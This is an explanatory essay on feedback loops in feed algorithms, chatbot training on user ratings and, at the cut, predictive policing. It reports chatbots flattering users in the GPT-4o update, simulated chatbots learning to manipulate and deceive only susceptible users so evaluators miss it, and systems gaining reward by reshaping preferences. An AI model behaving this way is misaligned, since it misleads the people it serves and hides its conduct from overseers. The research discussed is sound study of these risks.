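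*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but felt that their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Clicks, enjoyment and later approval can therefore favour different recommendations, and none of them settles which preference should count, especially once a system has helped to form it.

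### Switching the algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a feed in actual use changes political opinions. In 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which listed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers could therefore experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

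Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. To measure the effect of turning the algorithm on, the researchers took the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and compared those who had to switch with those who stayed. They measured the effect of turning it off by making the same comparison among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

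| Outcome | Algorithm stayed off | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm stayed on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
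| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the priority people gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points. It also made them view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, less favourably. All the differences between the first two columns of figures are statistically significant, and none of those between the last two are.

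Testing many questions separately makes a chance finding more likely, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be anywhere from a third of this estimate to nearly twice it.

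The index mixes different kinds of change. Someone who gives immigration a higher priority wants something different from the government, which is close to a preference shift, while coming to think that the Trump investigations undermine democracy is mainly a change in belief.

The effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party) was practically zero, at −0.004 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks. The changes in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

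### Why switching it off had no effect

The switching-off comparison had three times as many participants, so it would very probably have detected an opposite effect of the same size. Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes whom people follow, and that people keep following those accounts after the algorithm is switched off.

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%), more posts by political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and fewer posts by news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%).

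People who switched the algorithm on then followed more conservative activists. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who then switched the algorithm off would therefore keep part of its selection. This feedback loop works without retraining the algorithm, and its record is unusually clear because a follow is both a reaction to the ranking and an instruction about what to show next.

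Exposure alone does not explain whom people followed. The algorithm increased the share of posts by liberal activists about as much as the share by conservative ones (3.1 and 2.8 percentage points), yet only conservative activists gained followers. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts that Democrats saw, and from 52.4% to 54.2% of those that Republicans and independents saw, yet only Republicans and independents seemed to change their opinions. The effect apparently depended on people already being receptive.

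New follows can hardly account for the whole change in opinion. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, while anti-Zelensky sentiment rose by 7.4. People who switched to the algorithmic feed saw it every time they opened X, which could have influenced them whether or not they followed anyone new. New follows are needed to explain why that influence might last.

That part of the argument combines evidence from two different groups, since nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The people who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. They were slightly older and more often college-educated. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but these users may also have had some other trait, such as a stronger desire for control, that made them respond differently. Switching the algorithm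 on and then off for the same people would be a better test.

The result also comes from one platform in one summer, and X can change its algorithm at any time. A ranking that favoured both political sides equally might push different people in different directions, leaving average opinion little changed.

### Removing the algorithm at Meta

Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence suggested that feed algorithms had no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. After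 three months, their political knowledge and polarization had not changed detectably. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, two companion experiments, on reshared posts and on posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes.

These findings agree with the half of the X experiment that switched the algorithm off. The design tests what happens when long-standing users lose the algorithm for three months, so it cannot detect opinions they formed or accounts they followed during years of earlier use. The findings therefore do not show that the algorithm never influenced anyone, since its earlier effects could have lasted after it was removed.

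The comparison group is also a problem. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. People who kept the ordinary algorithm therefore received an unusually cautious version of it for part of the experiment. Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in that period. This could explain much of the finding that the algorithm displayed less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did. The changes bear less directly on the attitude results, but those also come from a comparison with a feed that Meta did not keep.

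Although the academics had registered their plan in advance, Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company that knows researchers are watching could improve its feed just for the length of the study.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Neither experiment isolates which posts matter. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one element of the feed. Their 1,256 participants used X through a browser extension in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of hostility or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four.

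After three days without changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. A week later, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each difference to about three years of the long-term trend in American politics.

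The estimates are imprecise, and both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06, and −4.79 to −0.17). The size of the effect bears little relation to the size of the change in the feed, since one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its controls and the other only 23% more. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more hostile posts reported more, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. The experiment had no later survey to test whether the change in warmth lasted.

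A week of re-ranking hostile posts changed feelings about the other party, but seven weeks of X's own algorithm did not. This may be because switching the whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. At Meta, for example, the chronological feed showed people more political content but, on Facebook, less incivility. The re-ranking experiment can detect the effect of hostile posts even among people who have used X for years. It cannot measure the overall effect of X's algorithm, because the researchers designed the intervention themselves.

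The researchers found no significant change in how much people used X, reposted or liked, and suggest that a platform could reduce hostility at little cost to its business. The test was too weak to support much confidence in that suggestion. Participants who saw extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, about twice the 0.52% in their control group, and even this difference was not statistically significant. The test could therefore have missed smaller changes that would still matter to a company that sells advertising.

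### When changing tastes pays

In all these experiments, people's opinions or feelings could have changed without any benefit to the system. It would be more troubling if a system increased its reward by changing its users. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that software that maximises clicks can succeed by making people more predictable, as well as by finding what they already like. The lender who could reduce prediction error by steering borrowers was in a similar position.

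Suppose a user clicks on balanced news 50% of the time and on angry commentary 40% of the time. Each day of angry commentary raises the user's click rate on it by 5 percentage points, up to a limit of 80%. A system that shows one item a day and maximises only that day's clicks will choose balanced news, and the user's taste will stay the same. Over 30 days, however, the expected total is 15 clicks for balanced news and about 22 for angry commentary. A system that maximises clicks over the whole period will therefore show angry commentary from the start, even though it gets fewer expected clicks on the first two days, because showing it makes the user more likely to click on it later.

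Now suppose the user starts out clicking on angry commentary 55% of the time. Even the system that counts only today's clicks will choose it, and the user's taste for it will grow as before, but this time as a side effect. One can tell the cases apart by asking what each system would do if the user's taste could not change. The system that counts only today's clicks would still choose angry commentary, because 55% is more than the 50% for balanced news. The long-run system in the first example would go back to balanced news, because a fixed 40% yields only 12 clicks over 30 days.

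X's published formula adds up predicted reactions to a single post, so any shift it causes in users' preferences is, as the formula is written, a side effect. The people who set the weights could still introduce an incentive to change preferences. If engineers test several versions of a feed for some weeks and keep the one that holds users longest, they may unintentionally select a version that changes tastes, without knowing why it did best. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike described a related problem in 2020. In their simulations, an outer process that selected among learning systems could bring out an incentive to change users, even though each system optimised only for immediate rewards.

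The field experiments described here cannot distinguish between the two kinds of system, because both would produce the same change in users. Telling them apart would require access to the company's objectives, training records and internal tests. The harm to a user might also be the same, but the remedy would differ, because removing long-run engagement from the objective would help with the first kind of system but not the second.

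### Retraining for two years

The field experiments lasted weeks or months and did not follow a model through repeated retraining. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues simulated two years of retraining, using records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening. Simulated users sometimes picked from a list of 20 recommendations and sometimes chose for themselves. At the end of each month, the researchers retrained the recommender on all the users' choices. They repeated the simulation with eight kinds of recommender and varied how often users picked from the list, from never to always.

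The variety of each person's choices and the variety of the whole population's choices can move in opposite directions. If nine people each listen to a different artist, and a recommender leads them all to the same three, each person hears more artists but the group hears fewer. In the Amazon simulation, greater reliance on recommendations left individual variety about the same or somewhat higher, but it concentrated total purchases on fewer products. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no reliance to 0.95 with full reliance. The coefficient is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across products and approaches 1 when a few products account for nearly all of them. In the music data, individual variety rose sharply with reliance, while collective variety changed little.

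Barlacchi and colleagues put more emphasis on the month-after-month fall in individual variety within each simulation, which they attribute to the feedback loop. But variety also fell when users never accepted a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be the whole cause. When choosing for themselves, the simulated users drew 40% of their options from generally popular items and another 40% from their own favourites, which would tend to narrow their choices anyway. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing simulations with and without it at the same date, and in that comparison individual variety is mostly higher with the recommender.

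The findings on shopping and music may not apply to politics, and nobody has shown that political feeds behave in this way. But the simulation suggests that a survey of individual users could miss a loss of variety across a platform. On X, posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so attention there also goes to what is already popular.

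### The platform's answer

X's documentation presents the feed as a reflection of its users, because the model infers what is relevant to each person from what they have liked, shared and replied to. This is partly true. Users choose whom to follow, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to negative feedback such as "not interested", so people could improve their feeds by giving that feedback.

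Staff at the company, not its users, decided that a reply should count for 27 reposts, and staff later changed that weight. Meta's staff likewise made the 63 emergency changes and then withdrew them. Identifiable people made these decisions, and each company could explain them if someone had the power to require it.

Feed ranking also affects the people who write posts. Experiments that change individual readers' feeds cannot detect this, because politicians and publishers carry on as before. In 2018, Facebook began to favour posts that drew comments and reshares, a change it called "meaningful social interactions". According to internal documents reported by *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021, European political parties complained that the change had pushed them towards negative messages. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative.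 This is the parties' own account, and they had a motive to blame Facebook for their tone. But the feedback loop they describe could affect even voters who never open the app, because a party may carry its new tone or positions into its other campaigning.

The European Union places the most explicit duties on platforms. Its Digital Services Act requires them to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and give qualified researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The following month it extended its investigation of X's recommender systems to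 cover X's switch to ranking with the AI model Grok. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its recommender system, broke the law.

The right to a feed without profiling resembles the switch that Gauthier and colleagues tested. Switching did not change the opinions of people who were already using the algorithmic feed. The right may do more for new users, who have not yet followed the accounts that the algorithm would have recommended. The duty to assess risks suits the problem better because it applies to what the company does to all its users and makes the Commission a forum that can demand an explanation.

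X has also become more open. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, the August 2026 code release came with a tool that lets frequent posters check whether X has labelled their account or posts. The tool helps people who want their posts to be seen, but it does not show readers how the feed has influenced them. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions whether releasing part of the code brings clarity when Grok's role in ranking is uncertain.

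In the United States, a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Families, school districts and state attorneys general have therefore sued over the design of the products, including endless scrolling and recommendations that keep children online. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million in total. Such cases bring executives and internal documents into court, but they concern addiction and harm to young people's mental health, and a voter whose political opinions changed because of a feed has no comparable claim.

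A platform that claims to have no editorial view, and merely to give people what they appear to want, may find it harder to claim First Amendment protection for its feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression, but expressly left open the case of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

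## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A social media feed selects from posts that other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for the person who asked and can adapt it to please them. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of earlier replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

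### How ratings become behaviour

A chatbot starts as a language model trained on a vast collection of writing to continue text. Its developer then trains it on examples of good replies, and after that by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them using several reward signals and updates the model to make the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

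People can't rate every response a model writes during training, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each response a score, r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The usual formula is

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

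Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a larger gap makes the higher-scoring response more likely to be chosen. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that score well.

The reward model learns to favour flattery from the raters' choices. Suppose two responses are equally accurate, but one also tells the user that the question was brilliant, and raters pick that one 60% of the time. The formula then gives it an advantage of 0.41. The reward model has no information about why the raters chose it.

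Reinforcement learning can amplify this slight preference. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting behaviour, and β is the weight of that penalty. If the chatbot began by writing both kinds of response equally often, the best trade-off between reward and penalty makes the odds of flattery e^(0.41/β) to 1. With β at 1, the chatbot flatters 60% of the time, which is how often raters prefer flattery. With β at 0.1, it flatters 98% of the time. The image model in Glickman and Sharot's experiment also exaggerated its raters' bias, but for a different reason.

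In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, examined a large set of human comparisons between responses and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher.

### Simulated users

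In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues simulated what could happen if a developer trained a chatbot directly on its users' feedback. Language models supplied the ratings and played the users, who wanted, for example, emotional support or help with a booking. The chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a chatbot learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else.

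An invented example shows why manipulating only susceptible users can raise approval, and why a company might miss it. Suppose half of all users approve of an honest reply, while 90% of susceptible users and 10% of the others approve of a manipulative one. If 2% of users are susceptible, average approval is 50% when the chatbot is honest with everyone, 11.6% when it manipulates everyone, and 50.8% when it manipulates only the susceptible. A manager who watches average approval would see it rise by less than one percentage point when the chatbot switches from honesty to manipulating every susceptible user.

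Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter the training conversations. These measures sometimes helped, but sometimes only made the manipulation subtler. The researchers wrote the susceptible characters themselves, so the simulations can't show how many real people would reward manipulation or how easily a chatbot could identify them.

A few months later, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on real users' ratings. In its accounts of what followed, the company described the model flattering users in general, not manipulating a susceptible few.

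### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

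The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a change in how ChatGPT used its memory of each user, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To see how an extra signal can do this, suppose a frank response scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up a fifth of the total, the frank response wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If they make up half, the same users and responses produce a win for the flattering one, by 0.70 to 0.60. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave the signals, or an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed.

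Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

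The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between versions and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of good advice would therefore pass, much as the lender's model at its stable point passed calibration. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model's behaviour rather than whether they enjoyed using it.

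OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B results were good. It also said it would give expert testers more weight, add a voluntary trial phase for some releases and announce even subtle updates. It planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback, which would discourage flattery that people later regret. But a chatbot trained for long-term satisfaction may also score better by changing what satisfies its users, like the feed that built up a taste for angry commentary because it counted clicks over a month.

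After public criticism, OpenAI explained its decision in unusual detail and accepted that interpreting users' feedback was "ultimately our responsibility". The criticism was some consequence for the company, but OpenAI chose what to disclose, and no outside body examined the reward signals or the decision to release.

### How flattering advice affects people

The GPT-4o accounts describe how users' reactions changed a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that chatbots also affect their users. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or proposed to do.

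On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper's headline finding is that models did so "49% more often", but its chart shows differences in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87% on these requests. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that all 2,000 writers were, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models' endorsement rate for statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts was 47%.

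These rates count only responses that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action, and most responses did neither. For a typical model, that left 885 responses to the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 to the 6,560 statements about harmful acts. The 47% rate is therefore a share of the explicit responses, not of all the harmful acts people mention to a model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title reports that counting implicit endorsements did not change the general pattern.

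The comparison also depends on which people serve as the human baseline. The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose posts with that verdict, though the results held when they used paid online raters instead. Strangers on a forum have no relationship to protect, whereas a friend might be kinder or more frank. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to a letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, the researchers accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant.

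The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot, GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

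| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live conversations, participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 10% less willing to repair the conflict. In an exploratory analysis of the messages participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Neither a warmer style nor a label naming the source significantly changed these effects, although people trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI.

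The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. They could also sound impartial. In one example from Stanford (2026), a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution". Participants described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" and "fair", and the effects were stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective.

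The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic rather than the flattering one making them less so. Cheng and colleagues found a neutral condition hard to create because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the live experiment, nobody outside the conflict judged who had been at fault, and the critical chatbot had instructions to find fault regardless. Some of its users may have ended up too willing to apologise. The study measured intentions after one conversation and did not check whether anyone reconciled.

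### Why users' preferences close the loop

Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. In the live conversations, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. If a developer trains the next model on such ratings, or keeps whichever version people return to most, the sycophancy that made users surer of themselves becomes more common. Meng, in a letter quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals".

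Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings, but OpenAI has reported that training on users' ratings probably made a chatbot more agreeable. There is therefore evidence for each half of the loop, but it comes from different people at different times. Nobody has followed the same users and the same model through several rounds of retraining to see whether the effect grows, levels off or makes users tired of praise.

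A chatbot may flatter people without any special instructions. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its ordinary settings. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more developed answers. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one.

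Researchers know less about what happens over months. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loop in which vulnerable people seek out an affirming chatbot, use it more and become more dependent on it. The paper cites a four-week experiment with 981 people in which those who chose to spend more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. But loneliness may also have led people to use the chatbot more. The paper also mentions reports of teenagers who died by suicide after long use of chatbots, and states that researchers have not established a direct causal link.

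### Newer models

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and their version of GPT-4o predates the update that made it more flattering. Developers have since reported progress. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to excessively discouraging "wet blanket" responses. A developer that measured only agreement could mistake this discouragement for honesty.

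OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that August, has no section on sycophancy. It does include tests using difficult simulated conversations about emotional reliance. In these, 96.1% of responses from the larger model, Sol, complied with policy, compared with 98.9% for the version before it, a result OpenAI considers comparable. On self-harm, the rate fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant decline, although OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users. The company may well run the sycophancy tests it promised in 2025, but the report includes no sycophancy results for outsiders to check.

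Reducing sycophancy may be technically easy in some settings. Lee cites a simulation from Georgia Tech in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut responses that affirmed delusions by 73.8%. The commercial problem is harder, because people may prefer a competitor's chatbot that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that the market will solve this, and suggest that regulators require audits of chatbots' behaviour before release. Hopkins and colleagues add that developers should have to monitor and disclose harms after release, as drug companies do.

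### Do ratings record stable preferences?

All of this assumes that a rating records what the rater actually prefers, which psychologists have reason to doubt. In choice-blindness experiments, a researcher asks someone to choose between two things, secretly swaps them, and asks the person to explain the choice. Many people don't notice the swap and give reasons for choosing the thing they had rejected.

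In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when their choices are swapped in the kind of comparison used to train reward models. Fifty people read pairs of AI responses, chose the better one and then justified their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the swapped-in response, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

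The swaps alone do not establish Wu's conclusion that people partly construct their preferences while answering. Participants could no longer see both responses, the texts meant little to them, and some may have noticed the swap but trusted the page or kept quiet. Some participants who reported no problem gave justifications that matched their original choice. A person can also forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still pick the same one if asked again. To test directly whether preferences are stable, a researcher would have to show people the same pairs a week later. The experiment does give good reason to distrust people's explanations of their ratings, which a developer might otherwise use to find out whether raters were rewarding accuracy or flattery.

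Wu also tested the effect of unreliable ratings by reversing some of the choices in a standard set of comparisons before training reward models on them. In the smaller model, reversing about 16% of the choices halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. In a larger model, halving the gap took about 33%. Accuracy, the usual measure, is how often the model ranks a pair correctly. It changed little at first, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of choices were reversed.

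In another test, the reward models picked the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt. A model trained with half the choices reversed did no better than picking at random, but the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of responses grew. A developer who relied on those scores would believe the chatbot was improving.

With enough ratings, random errors in both directions partly cancel out, leaving a weaker signal. But if most raters share a liking for flattery and lean towards agreement when they are unsure, more ratings will only measure that bias more precisely. Close calls matter a great deal, since reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

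Replacing human raters with language models would not necessarily help. Wu had language models choose between responses, then pressed them to change their choices. The 13 models with comparable results did so at a median rate of 91.4%. A sycophantic rater could make the chatbot it trains sycophantic too.

### Which preference should a chatbot serve?

Suppose a user has quarrelled with their sister and wants to make up. Over several months, a chatbot keeps telling the user that their anger is justified, and the user comes to want no further contact. If the user had heard the sister's side early on, they would have been somewhat hurt but would still have wanted to reconcile. The table gives invented ratings out of 10 for how good each outcome is according to each preference.

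| Preference | Reconciliation | No contact |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, before the conversations | 8 | 3 |
| Later, after months of agreement | 4 | 9 |
| Informed, after hearing the sister's side | 7 | 5 |

A chatbot that maximises the user's final satisfaction does best by encouraging the break, because changing the user's wishes and then satisfying them scores 9, while helping with a reconciliation and leaving those wishes alone scores 8. The user would sincerely approve. Scoring a system on the user's later preferences therefore rewards it for creating preferences that are easy to satisfy.

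The break scores only 3 when judged by the earlier preference, so the chatbot gains nothing by encouraging it. But this standard also blocks changes of mind that happen for good reasons, and over a lifetime it would hold people to what they wanted when they first logged in. If the user discovered that the sister had been stealing from their mother, a chatbot judged by the original wish would still press for reconciliation.

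The informed preference seems to avoid both problems, and many philosophers have defined a person's good in terms of what the person would want with full information. But nobody can observe this preference. Someone has to decide which facts count, and the order in which a person learns them may affect what they end up wanting. A developer who claims to serve users' informed preferences could justify almost any influence by saying that users would agree if they knew more.

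Some of the apparent change may be in the user's beliefs. If the user now avoids their sister because the chatbot led them to believe, wrongly, that she had lied, correcting that belief might restore their wish to reconcile. But there may be no false belief to correct if the user has come to value independence over family.

Carroll and colleagues formalised the problem in 2024. Reinforcement learning normally uses a fixed function to score each action. They let the score also depend on the person's current preferences, and let the system's actions change those preferences. A designer must then decide whether to add up the scores using the person's initial preferences, their preferences at each moment, their final preferences, or some combination. They compared several such rules and found that each either gave the system an incentive to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too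 cautious to be useful.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should govern how AI changes preferences instead of treating preferences as fixed targets. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. The user in the example might want comfort tonight and a good relationship with the sister over a lifetime, and a thumbs-up mostly records the wish for comfort. Kanwal and Tran want changes in preferences to rest on sound information, be free of manipulation, and be ones the person would endorse on reflection.

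The case for limiting a chatbot's influence is strong when the user can't easily see it and the company profits from it. Cheng and colleagues' participants mistook flattery for objectivity, so they had little reason to discount it. One company's reward signals also affect hundreds of millions of people, far more than a friend who always agreed would. And the user in the example did not ask the chatbot to help them stop wanting a relationship with their sister.

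But all advice and education shape what people want. Kanwal and Tran themselves point out that societies do this deliberately, as when schools try to make children fair and tolerant or public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. A chatbot could hardly offer an unfamiliar idea without ever affecting a preference. Even refusing to comment would influence what happens next, because it would leave the user's present wish in place.

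This reply works as an argument against banning influence, but not against limiting how a chatbot exerts it. A good teacher gives reasons that a pupil can examine, and parents and inspectors can object to the curriculum. A chatbot could likewise ask what the sister might say, and tell the user when it has only one side of the story. It would still influence the user, but by raising points that the user could reject.

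Asking users afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed is a weaker safeguard, because the chatbot's influence may have produced that approval. Asking people beforehand what kinds of influence they would accept would be a better test, as would comparing them with similar people who received different advice.

Developers already answer the question when they choose what to reward. A thumbs-up records what the user thinks just after reading a reply, while a measure of long-term satisfaction records what they think after the chatbot has influenced them for longer. OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, which would give more weight to what they want before a conversation starts. However, a user who is already angry with their sister might choose the most agreeable personality.

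## Predictive policing and the data patrols bring back

Police officers can record only the crimes they see or hear about, so software that influences where they go also influences what they record. Chatbot ratings don't have this limit, because users can rate replies from anywhere. Police officers who receive a forecast also have the authority to stop, search and arrest someone who has never seen it.

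Predictive policing means using past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* traces the term to the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on forecasting. A place-based system estimates the crime rate in each small area of a city, and commanders send patrols to the areas with the highest estimates. A person-based system scores individuals on how likely they are to be involved in crime.

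The best-known place-based system was PredPol, which police in Los Angeles and other American cities used. Its formula came from the study of earthquakes and their aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe how it works:

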